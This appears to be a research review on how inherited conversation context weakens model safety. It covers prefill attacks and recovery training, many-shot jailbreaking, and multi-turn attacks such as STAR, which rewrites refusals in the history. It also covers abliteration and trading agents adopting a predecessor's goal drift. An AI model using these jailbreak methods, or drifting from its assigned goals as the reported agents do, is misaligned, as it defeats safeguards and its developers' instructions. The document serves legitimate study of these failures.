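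Bach and colleagues place more emphasis on a token's position. An early token influences every later prediction, so it receives training signals from many parts of the answer, whereas a late token contributes little beyond its own prediction. They also looked for tokens that the base model favours more than the safety-trained model does. There were more of these in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, and most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Penalising these tokens during generation reduced the success rate of four-token prefills against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on general benchmarks.

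The improvement is large, but it doesn't show that punctuation causes the problem. The penalty grows with the gap between the two models' scores, so it pushes the output away from the base model and exaggerates everything that safety training changed.

The two explanations also differ on how easily a model should learn an unexpected refusal. If a model learns little from later tokens because they are predictable, it should learn such a refusal easily, however late it comes. If a late position itself weakens the signal, a late refusal should be harder to learn, even when it is unexpected.

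### Training models to turn back

Qi and colleagues had already tried putting refusals in unexpected places. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. In half of the cases $k$ was zero, which is an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it was a random number from 1 to 100. The safety part of the training loss was

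$$-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k}).$$

Only the refusal is a training target, so the model practises breaking off a harmful answer without learning to write one. The rest of the training data paired harmless instructions with the model's original replies, which kept its everyday behaviour stable.

The success rate of five-token prefills fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of forty-token prefills from 57.0% to 4.5%. An attack that adds an optimised string to the user's request also succeeded less often, falling from 65.6% to 19.0% on one benchmark. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. So few examples taught the model to refuse deep inside an answer that the predictability explanation fits better than the positional one, though both effects could be present.

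Lyu and colleagues found a gap in this training. They let the model begin with a refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random point, and had the model continue from there. They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first was further trained on ordinary refusals, the second on recovering from harmful openings, as in the method of Qi and colleagues, and the third on recovering from harmful passages inserted later. For each of the third version's training examples, the researchers tried 32 positions for the passage and picked the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded at each length of harmful passage.

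| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inserted later, 25 tokens | Inserted later, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from later insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training models to recover from harmful openings helped against both attacks, but much less against the one not covered in training. The protection also weakened as prefills got longer. The training openings were 50 tokens long, and prefills of 100 tokens succeeded about five times as often as prefills of 25. Inherited answers in a real product can run to thousands of tokens, far longer than any tested here.

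Training on later insertions closed most of the gap on Llama-2, with similar gains on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But on Gemma it protected less well against ordinary prefills than the older method did, with attacks succeeding 13.8–29.2% of the time compared with 7.1–22.6%. Models seem to learn to recover mainly from the kinds of interruption they were trained on, which suggests that developers would need to include a wide variety in training.

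Newer models may also be harder to fix. Bach and colleagues turned their penalty into a training method in which each model learned from an exaggerated version of its own safety training, with an extra penalty on tokens the base model favoured. On Llama-2-7B-Chat this reduced prefill success from 23.0% to 0.5%, about as well as the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, which reached 0.8%. The method was less effective on the newer models, where prefills had succeeded much more often before the training. The rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B and from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. For Qwen-3, the researchers also counted the safe answers that discussed safety, which rose from 9 out of 384 before the training to 196 afterwards.

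Some defences make models more resistant to prefills without training on them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence designed against hostile prompts. It cut the average success rate of prefills of 5 to 25 tokens from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, but prefills still succeeded 83.5–87.5% of the time on Llama3-8B. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) divides safety training into stages. Compared with a standard method, this made three models more robust to prefills and, on average, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer.

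Another approach teaches a model to draft an answer and then check it before replying. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that a prefill lowered such a model's average safety score by only 3.68%. But that prefill followed the model's own format and began with a promise to check the plan for safety. The result is therefore little evidence about prefills that skip the check, which is the kind that succeeded against GPT-OSS.

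Developers of open-weight models worry that someone will remove the safety training by training the models further on harmful examples, and two methods, TAR and SEAM, aim to prevent this. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, from the ICML 2026 conference, reports that two simple attacks raised attack success rates against such defences from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. One was a prefill, and the other was abliteration, which edits the weights to remove a direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing. According to the abstract, these defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment".

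Kuo and colleagues tested the same two attacks on TAR and SEAM, separately and together, and found that the weight edits caused nearly all of the increase in harmful answers. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model protected by SEAM, the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 2% to 6% with the prefill and to 73% with the weight edits. Combining the two did not raise the rate further. The scoring favoured the weight edits because it counted up to 96 versions of the edit as one attack, while the prefill was a single fixed opening of the weak, general kind. Combining the attacks had more effect on a 3-billion-parameter model, where the rate reached 20% with the prefill, 41% with the weight edits and 80% with both.

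These results show that someone who holds the weights can attack a model without starting its answer. They don't show that recovery training fails, because neither TAR nor SEAM trains a model to recover from a harmful opening. But recovery training can also be undone. Qi and colleagues found that their improved model was still vulnerable to further training on harmful examples.

Some evidence also suggests that taking over between turns is less dangerous than taking over in the middle of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers inserted the tag that opens an assistant turn partway through an answer and examined the model's internal activations at that point. Those activations clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation became clearer as the answer got longer. Activations at the answer's own words separated them much less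 well. The model had information about the harm that its continuation didn't reflect. When a model takes over between turns, a new tag follows all the inherited text, whereas a prefill comes after the tag. Success rates for prefills may therefore overstate the risk when a user changes models between messages, but they apply more directly to a fallback model that continues a partial answer.

### Which providers still accept prefill

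A provider can also refuse to let developers begin the answer, as Anthropic does for Claude models after the 4.5 generation. Anthropic is retiring the older models that still allow it. Its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) schedule the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November and warn that code that prefills answers for Claude Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5, its October successor. Some tools work around the restriction. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how Agno, a toolkit for building agents, adds a user message when a conversation would otherwise end with an assistant turn. Claude then treats the supplied text as a finished turn and starts a new one.

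Several other providers offer prefill as a documented feature. DeepSeek accepts it in a beta version of its interface, and DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* shows that developers can supply the model's reasoning as well as the start of its answer. That option deserves particular attention in safety tests because imitated reasoning worked so well for Struppek and colleagues. Alibaba Cloud's *Specify prefix continuation (Partial mode)* documents prefill for the company's Qwen models. Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow, a company that hosts open-weight models, also support it. Support varies enough that LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many providers, includes a function for checking whether a model accepts prefill (*Pre-fix Assistant Messages*).

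Providers can't enforce rules about who begins an open-weight model's answer, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer decides where the assistant's turn begins. Protection therefore has to come from the weights.

Anthropic has also begun to check for some edits to earlier turns. When a program sends a record of Claude's reasoning back to one of the newest models, Anthropic verifies that everything before the record is unchanged. The check covers all accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic introduced the check to stop distillation, in which someone uses one model's output to train another without permission. People could get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning by rewriting earlier turns.

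Any protection the check gives against planted misconduct is a limited side effect. Developers can choose to have the affected reasoning removed, and the edited conversation then goes through. According to Anthropic's documentation, they can also add a turn from another company's model to the end of a conversation without failing the check. An attacker who can't start Claude's next answer can still supply complete assistant turns that show Claude complying.

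## Many-shot prompts and long conversations

A prefill supplies only the opening of one answer, but someone who can write complete assistant turns can supply hundreds in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, then add a new request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that this worked on the leading models of the time. It is an extreme case of inherited context because every earlier assistant turn is off-policy and shows harmful compliance.

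### Hundreds of bad examples

Anil and colleagues wrote the examples with a model that had learned to follow instructions but had not learned to refuse. They collected hundreds of harmful requests with compliant answers, shuffled them, laid them out as a dialogue with the target model and put the real request at the end. They sent the whole dialogue to the target as a single message.

On Claude 2.0 the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256. For requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on all five models in the comparison, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The examples didn't have to match the final request. When the request was for help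 with deception, a mixture of topics that left out deception worked about as well as examples of deception itself, though examples about discrimination alone failed.

The effect of adding examples followed a power law. For $n$ examples,

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n)\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K.$$

The left side is large when a harmful answer is improbable. $C$ sets where the curve starts, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as examples accumulate, and $K$ is a floor. If $K$ is zero, bringing the left side down to some level $L$ takes

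$$n=(C/L)^{1/\alpha}$$

examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $C/L$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so that an attacker needs 100 examples. Training that doubles $C$ raises this to 400, which is a nuisance for the attacker but little more. Training that halves $\alpha$ raises it to 10,000.

Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised the starting point and left the slope about the same. This was true of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and training on many-shot prompts that contained up to ten examples and were followed by a harmless reply. The same kind of curve described how models learn harmless tasks from examples, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster. The researchers therefore suspected that it would be hard to remove the weakness without damaging models' ability to learn from examples.

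Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a better result by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing between 8 and 65 bad examples followed by a proper reply. This flattened the slope, to about zero in several tests. With prompts of up to 48 examples, the original model often gave inappropriate answers and the fine-tuned model almost never did. The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

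Prompt length may explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested with up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery tested only prompts no longer than those they had trained on. Their model may have learned to resist the attack only at the lengths it was trained on, much as recovery training protected less well against longer prefills. They estimate that on one test set the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, four times as much text as their context window could hold.

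The two studies also found different effects from changing the tags that mark who is speaking. Ackerman and Panickssery removed the real tags from the attacker's text, so the attacker had to imitate them in plain text, and this alone stopped the attack on three of four test sets. They reason that in training, text under the assistant tag is usually on-policy and well behaved, while user text can be anything. On Claude 2.0, however, swapping the tags or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" left the slope unchanged and, if anything, made the attack stronger. It is therefore unclear how much safer it is for a user to paste an old model's answers into a new chat than for the new model to receive them as assistant turns.

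Providers can also stop such prompts before a model answers. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reports that prompts with 256 examples never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI's filters blocked them. How the model would have responded without the filters is unknown. A filter that looks for hundreds of harmful examples might also easily miss a short conversation with one or two.

### A simple model of context against weights

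The toy calculation about fake reviews extends naturally to many turns. Let $o_0$ be the odds, before any history, that the assistant is the obliging character and not the careful one. Let $\lambda_i$ be the number of times more probable inherited turn $i$ is under the obliging character than under the careful one. In the café example it was 0.90/0.02, or 45. If the turns are independent pieces of evidence, then after $n$ of them

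$$\log o_n=\log o_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\lambda_i.$$

Training sets the first term on the right, and the inherited context supplies the other terms. Suppose the prior odds of bad behaviour are one in a million. The odds become even after about 145 examples if each example multiplies them by 1.1, or after six if each multiplies them by ten.

Training can lower either the prior odds or the $\lambda_i$. If it makes the prior odds a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs about 72 more examples in the first case but only three more in the second. Bringing every $\lambda_i$ down to 1 removes the problem at any length, because a bad turn then leaves the odds unchanged. Lowering the prior odds roughly corresponds to moving the start of the power-law curve, and lowering the $\lambda_i$ to flattening it.

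Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, fitted a version of this model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed it up to 128 yes-or-no answers in keeping with a persona, such as a psychopathic one, and measured the probability that its next answer would match. In their version the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples $N$:

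$$\log o_N=b+\gamma N^{1-\delta}.$$

$b$ is the prior, $\gamma$ is the weight of the first example, and $\delta$, which is between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of each further example. The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. It also predicted well how many examples it would take for the persona to become dominant.

With the slower growth at $\delta=0.5$, the six examples in the invented case become 36, and the 145 become about 21,000. But a close fit to a small model's averaged one-word answers does not mean that the network calculates odds. Bigelow and colleagues also chose their personas partly because the model picked them up quickly.

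Simply adding up the effects of the examples is inaccurate, partly because examples are rarely independent. The hundredth answer on one topic adds little to the previous ninety-nine. This may be why examples about discrimination did not carry over to deception, while a varied set did.

The sum also ignores the order of the turns, which matters a good deal. Anil and colleagues placed example refusals before an attack of 205 examples, and its success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. But *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that adding one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt substantially reduced success rates on open-weight and commercial models. If every turn counted equally, one safe example could not offset so many harmful ones. A reasoning model's own reasoning also comes after the inherited turns, so it may have a similar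 effect.

Finally, a model may detect that someone is manipulating it. A long run of harmful answers is as consistent with a forged transcript as with an obliging assistant. Suppose training has set the prior odds of a forgery at one in a thousand and those of an obliging assistant at one in a million. Each harmful answer raises both odds by the same factor, so a forgery remains a thousand times more likely than an obliging assistant, however many answers there are. A model that refuses when a forgery seems likely will therefore keep refusing. On this account, more examples might even make a model more cautious.

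### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make its answers worse on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues reported in 2025 that examples in a prompt can have the same effect without changing the model's weights. They explained it as a conflict between being safe and following the context.

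In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports and then asked it 64 other questions. When the advice appeared as questions and answers for the model to continue, 30.6% of its answers were misaligned after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice. When the same advice appeared as excerpts from documents, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%. Some of the 64 questions touched on money or physical risk, but the rates were only slightly lower on the 35 unrelated to either.

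Misalignment did not rise steadily with the number of examples. The table gives the share of Gemini's coherent answers that were misaligned, for the financial advice and for a set of false beliefs.

| Examples in the prompt | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

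For the financial advice, two examples had more effect than 64, and refusals became more common as the prompt grew, so a short inherited history isn't automatically safer than a long one. These results would fit a model that increasingly suspects manipulation. But Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for the table, so the particular examples added at each step could also explain the weaker effect.

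The effect also varied greatly between models. After eight pieces of financial advice, 10.9% of Grok 4.1's answers and 1.6% of Kimi K2.5's were misaligned. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but there were only 32 answers per condition, and a model with a true rate of 5% would give none in about one such test in five. Several smaller open-weight models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent.

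### Long conversations with a persistent user

In a many-shot prompt, the attacker invents the whole history. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied histories that the tested model had written itself. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for the answer, and the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 judged every reply.

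For short conversations, the researchers let each side write two alternative messages at every turn and followed all the branches up to the assistant's sixth reply, repeating this ten times. For long conversations, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request, up to the 51st reply. The paper counts messages from both sides, so it calls these points depth 11 and depth 101. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier judged safe.

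| Model | Medical: 1st reply | 6th | 51st | Weapons: 1st reply | 6th | 51st |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 46% | 28% | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 43% | 22% | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 85% | 38% | 15% | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the decline came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B's log-odds changed about three times as much between the first and sixth replies as over the next 45 replies. This is consistent with each further turn having less effect, but the same pattern would appear if the user made the best arguments first.

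All of these histories are on-policy, so a model's unsafe rate after its own history, $R_{B\to B}$, can be high late in a conversation even without a switch. To measure the effect of a switch at the 51st reply, a tester would need to compare the unsafe rate after the switch with $R_{B\to B}$ at that same point, not with the model's nearly perfect record on first requests.

Salmani and Lewis offer some support for the idea that the models' own concessions made them less likely to refuse later. As the conversations went on, the classifier judged more of the user's messages safe while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, so increasingly blatant requests do not explain the decline. But they caution that the result does not show accumulated context to be the sole cause. A user can pursue a harmful aim through innocent-looking follow-ups that refer back to earlier messages. The number of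 turns, the user's arguments and the assistant's earlier replies all increased together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The classifier may also have judged late replies more harshly because of the conversation around them. The study used only two requests, so it shows that a steep decline can happen but not how common it is.

### What changes inside the model

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, looked for signs of such a decline in a model's internal activations. In their method, STAR, a helper model rewords a harmful request, frames it with a professional role and steers the target model through up to seven turns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually gave a fully harmful answer to 74.0% of requests and GPT-4o to 94.5%, though both are now old models. When the target refuses, STAR replaces the refusal in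 the stored history with a harmless remark, so the target continues from a record edited in the attacker's favour.

The internal measurements come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct alone. The projection $v\cdot\hat r$ measures how strongly the refusal signal is present, where $v$ is the model's activation and $\hat r$ is the direction associated with refusing, which abliteration removes. In the final layer, the projection was 2.35 for the plain harmful request. Under STAR, it was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and slightly below zero after the third.

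About 94% of the fall in the refusal signal came with the first turn, when the request had been reworded and framed with a respectable role but little history had built up. This looks more like a jump than the steady drift Li and colleagues describe, which they attribute to the model conditioning on its own compliant replies. They also point out that harmless technical or creative conversations show little refusal signal. A low value may therefore mean only that the request no longer looked harmful to the model, which is a different failure from knowingly giving in.

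Intervening on the activations is a better test of cause. Bigelow and colleagues added a multiple $m$ of a persona's direction to Llama's activations and found that, for moderate values, this shifted the log-odds by an amount proportional to $m$:

$$\log o_N=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\delta}.$$

Pushing the model towards the persona had much the same effect as giving it more examples, and pushing it away increased the number of examples it needed to adopt the persona. For simple personas, then, context and an internal change can substitute for each other. Liu and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-OSS-20B. They found a direction that tracked the combination of harmful examples and an instruction to continue them, but pushing the model along it did not make its answers misaligned.

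### The user's turns and the assistant's turns

When one model takes over from another, the user may be entirely innocent. What matters then is the effect of the earlier assistant turns by themselves. With the user's turns $u$ held fixed, it is

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid u,a_{\text{bad}})-\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid u,a_{\text{good}}),$$

where $a_{\text{bad}}$ and $a_{\text{good}}$ are two versions of the assistant's side of the history.

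One test by Anil and colleagues comes close to this. In its examples, users asked harmless questions and the assistant answered with insults. With enough examples, Claude 2.0 insulted the user almost every time. Bad assistant turns can therefore change a model's behaviour even without a harmful request, at least in a 2023 model given a great many of them.

In a newer model, a few such turns did much less. Liu and colleagues placed eight pieces of reckless advice in real assistant turns and followed them with an unrelated question. Gemini's answers were misaligned 4.8% of the time after the financial advice and 1.0% after the sports advice. On the same questions, examples written out in a prompt for the model to continue had produced rates above 50%. The large effect returned when the user's last message asked the model to keep to the style and attitude of its earlier replies:

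| Model and advice in the history | Assistant turns, plain question | Assistant turns, user asks to continue | Tool results, user asks to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 1.9% |

In a separate test with documents, the request to continue did no harm when the documents held safe advice, so the harm required both the request and bad advice. An ordinary user might make that request innocently, for example by asking a new model to carry on in the same way as the last one. Grok mostly resisted bad advice that came from a tool, but Gemini did not, so labelling the source of text helps only some models. When a user's message contained both the bad advice and the request to continue it, a firmer label, a system message marking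 that material as untrusted evidence, cut Gemini's misaligned answers from between 40% and 56% to none in 105. Liu and colleagues did not test this label against attacks designed to get around it.

In STAR, where the user is hostile, most of the attack's strength came by contrast from the user's wording and role-play. Removing the conversation history altogether lowered its success rate on Llama-3-8B by 25.5%, more than removing any other part of the method, but the rate was still roughly 70%. The drop is also a rough upper limit on what the assistant's turns contributed in that test, because removing the history also removed the user's earlier messages.

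Li and colleagues also kept the final request fixed and inserted a refusal earlier in the conversation. The model complied less wherever the refusal appeared, and the effect was strongest when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. Earlier assistant turns can therefore protect a model as well as mislead it, and a product that deletes one model's refusal before a second model retries the request may remove that protection.

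## Trading agents that take over from a weaker model

A model that takes over an agent's job inherits the results of the agent's decisions as well as the text of its history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when those decisions served the wrong goal. They had newer models take over a simulated investment fund from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had gradually stopped pursuing the goal in its instructions. Researchers call this goal drift.

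### The simulated fund

The simulation comes from *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). The agent manages a portfolio for a fictional hedge fund. In the system prompt, which contains standing instructions placed before the conversation, the developer tells the agent to maximise profits and completely ignore emissions. At each step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives new money, a list of stocks and growth forecasts, and it uses tools to look up emissions and trade stocks. The profitable stocks are not the low-emission ones, so the agent can't pursue both profit and low emissions with the same money.

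Meanwhile, the agent receives messages that encourage it to pursue the other goal. For instance, a groundwater institute might write about contamination near the fund's facilities. None of the messages orders the agent to change its goal, but once it starts buying low-emission stocks, it receives others praising the new direction. Arike and colleagues found that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, qualities that developers train into models.

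Menon and colleagues tested eight variants of six models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They ran each trading experiment with ten random seeds, which determine the stocks and messages that appear. They measured drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{S_t-M_t}{T_t}\right),$$

where $S_t$ is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, $M_t$ is the money in the other stocks and $T_t$ is the total budget. If 70% of the budget is in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones, the score is $0.5-0.5\,(0.7-0.3)=0.3$. When the agent has invested everything, the score is simply the share in the wrong stocks. It describes the portfolio as it currently stands, so an agent can return to zero by selling what it should not hold. Arike and colleagues had used two separate scores, one for buying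 the wrong stocks and one for failing to sell them.

### Steady alone, unsteady after a takeover

When each model worked from the start, the seven newer variants hardly drifted over 30 steps, while GPT-4o-mini drifted substantially. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models continue one of GPT-4o-mini's drifting runs for ten more steps under the same pressure.

Qwen3 and the non-reasoning version of Gemini adopted the drift and generally made it worse. In one reply, Qwen3 praised a renewable-energy holding for "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", a commitment that contradicted its instructions. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified profit as the goal but did not fully restore the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

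A test that ran each model alone would have rated all seven as about equally reliable. With $R$ measuring drift rather than unsafe replies, $R_{B\to B}$ (each model running alone) was close to zero for every model, while $R_{A\to B}$ (the same model taking over from a weaker one) ranged from near zero to substantial. There is a similar gap on ordinary reasoning problems. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier assistant mistakes in the conversation. After two mistakes, the two accuracies were almost unrelated for GPT-4.1 (a correlation of 0.13) but more closely related for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

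The takeover results are rough, however. Most models behaved quite differently from one run to the next, and ten runs can easily miss an occasional failure. All ten runs also continued the same GPT-4o-mini history, and a history from another drifting run might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

Besides GPT-4o-mini's own turns, the newer models inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. Because GPT-4o-mini had drifted, the conversation would also include messages praising the fund's new direction, which a model that never drifted would not have received. Qwen3 seems to have responded to this praise, since the same reply mentioned the fund's growing reputation and "positive recognition". To separate these influences, a tester could give a model the same portfolio with a clean conversation, or the same conversation with the praise removed. Menon and colleagues did neither.

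### Changing goals partway through

In a second set of tests, the system prompt contained two goals. The agent first had to minimise emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per quarter, and then switch immediately to maximising profits. Nobody told it when the fund had reached the target, so it had to check for itself. The first phase lasted either 16 or 32 steps.

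When they handled the whole task themselves, the newer models consistently recognised that the second phase had begun. Most then showed little drift, but Qwen3 and both versions of Claude had trouble acting on this after the 32-step phase. In the takeover, GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten steps of the second, and the newer models then had ten steps to correct the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently reached a drift score of zero after the 16-step phase, and only GPT-5.1 did after the 32-step phase. GPT-5-mini, which had been reliable in the first takeover, did not do so consistently after either.

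The models that fell short after the 32-step phase generally put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old low-emission ones. In one run, Qwen3, which had handled both phases itself, called two holdings prime candidates for sale but kept them because it had no explicit order to sell. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agent to reallocate earlier investments too.

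Keeping the old stocks is a failure to follow instructions, but it differs from adopting the previous model's goal. It may also explain part of the effect of history length. If every quarter brings the same amount of money, prices stay constant and GPT-4o-mini puts everything into low-emission stocks, it hands over 26 quarters' worth of the wrong stocks after a 16-step phase. A successor that invests its own ten quarters perfectly but sells nothing ends with a drift score of $26/36$, or about 0.72. After a 32-step phase, the same behaviour gives $42/52$, or about 0.81. The score therefore rises with the length of the history even if the successor makes identical decisions.

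Arike and colleagues had already found that older models consistently drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks. This weakness could also matter for safety, because a model that takes over half-finished sabotage might do no further damage but leave the existing damage in place.

### Inheriting one's own conduct

Menon and colleagues suspected that a model might follow its own earlier messages more readily than another model's, because earlier research suggested that models can recognise and tend to favour their own writing. In their goal-reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then edited the system prompt to make reducing emissions the only goal, without announcing the change in the conversation, and the same model continued for ten more steps. They counted the switch as successful if the model's average drift from the old profit goal was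 above 0.8 over those ten steps.

The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3 and the non-reasoning version of Claude consistently kept maximising profit. With reasoning, Claude usually switched. In one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate", although its earlier trades had been correct under the old prompt, which it could no longer see.

An on-policy history can therefore mislead a model when its instructions have changed. But the test does not show whether a model's own words influence it more than another model's, because no model faced the same reversal with a history written by another model. The other experiments give only a loose comparison, because the inherited run was twice as long and the two tests required changes in opposite directions. The non-reasoning version of Gemini adopted GPT-4o-mini's drift but abandoned its own earlier strategy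 without difficulty, the opposite of what the researchers suspected. Qwen3 followed the history in both cases.

Arike and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of authorship. Their agent had to pursue profit in the first phase of a task and lower emissions in the second, and they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini each continue from the other's first-phase history. Both models had pursued profit properly, ending the first phase with more than 95% of the portfolio in the matching stocks, so their histories showed much the same conduct and differed mainly in wording and reasoning. GPT-4o-mini drifted less after Claude's histories than after its own, at every length tested. Claude bought some of the wrong stocks after GPT-4o-mini's histories, which it never did in 240 runs with its own.

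They tested the explanation that the stronger model's reasoning contained reminders of the final goal, which helped whichever model came next. If so, the content of the history matters more than whether the same model wrote it. However, most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Claude still drifted much less than GPT-4o-mini on every history they shared. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of dialogue quality, also suggests that content matters. In one of its categories, most models did better when a history written by GPT-5.5 replaced their own, because their own earlier replies had introduced outdated information.

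### Why some models drift

Unclear instructions explain some of the drift. In most of the trading tests, the system prompt told the agent to apply its goal to the entire budget, including money already invested. When Menon and colleagues removed that sentence, GPT-5-mini no longer returned fully to the profit goal after taking over, as it had in the first takeover. The other models did about the same or slightly worse without the sentence, except for the non-reasoning version of Gemini, which did slightly better. The models that drifted most did so even with the clearer wording.

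Repeating the instructions may not help either. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) studied groups of models playing games together, in which antisocial behaviour could spread from one model to another. Repeating the system prompt often made the spread worse.

The models that resist drift may instead be better at obeying the system prompt. To test this, Menon and colleagues put the profit goal in the system prompt and followed it with a user message that told the agent to minimise emissions. They removed the other pressures and counted a run as obedient if the average drift from the system prompt's goal stayed below 0.2. The table compares the results with the three takeovers from GPT-4o-mini and the goal-reversal test.

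| Model | Obeyed the system prompt over the user | Takeovers with consistent full recovery | Changed goal in the reversal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | In every run | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | In every run | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Qwen3-235B | Next most often | 0 of 3 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | More often than without reasoning | 0 of 3 | Usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rarely | 0 of 3 | No |
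| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Rarely | 1 of 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Rarely | 0 of 3 | Yes |

Obedience to the user was a poor predictor of how models handled the takeovers and the reversal. Qwen3 came third on this test but did badly in both, while the Gemini models usually obeyed the user yet adapted easily when the system prompt changed. The mismatch is less surprising because the test measures how a model responds when a user openly asks for a change. A model trained to be helpful may reasonably comply, but an inherited history contains no such request.

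Pattern copying fits the evidence better. Arike and colleagues first ruled out the simplest alternative, that the system prompt loses influence as the conversation gets longer, by replacing the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length. Drift was much lower on nearly every measure. They then restored the user's messages but replaced all the agent's actions with random text. Drift scores rose with the number of these random turns, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to be the most affected.

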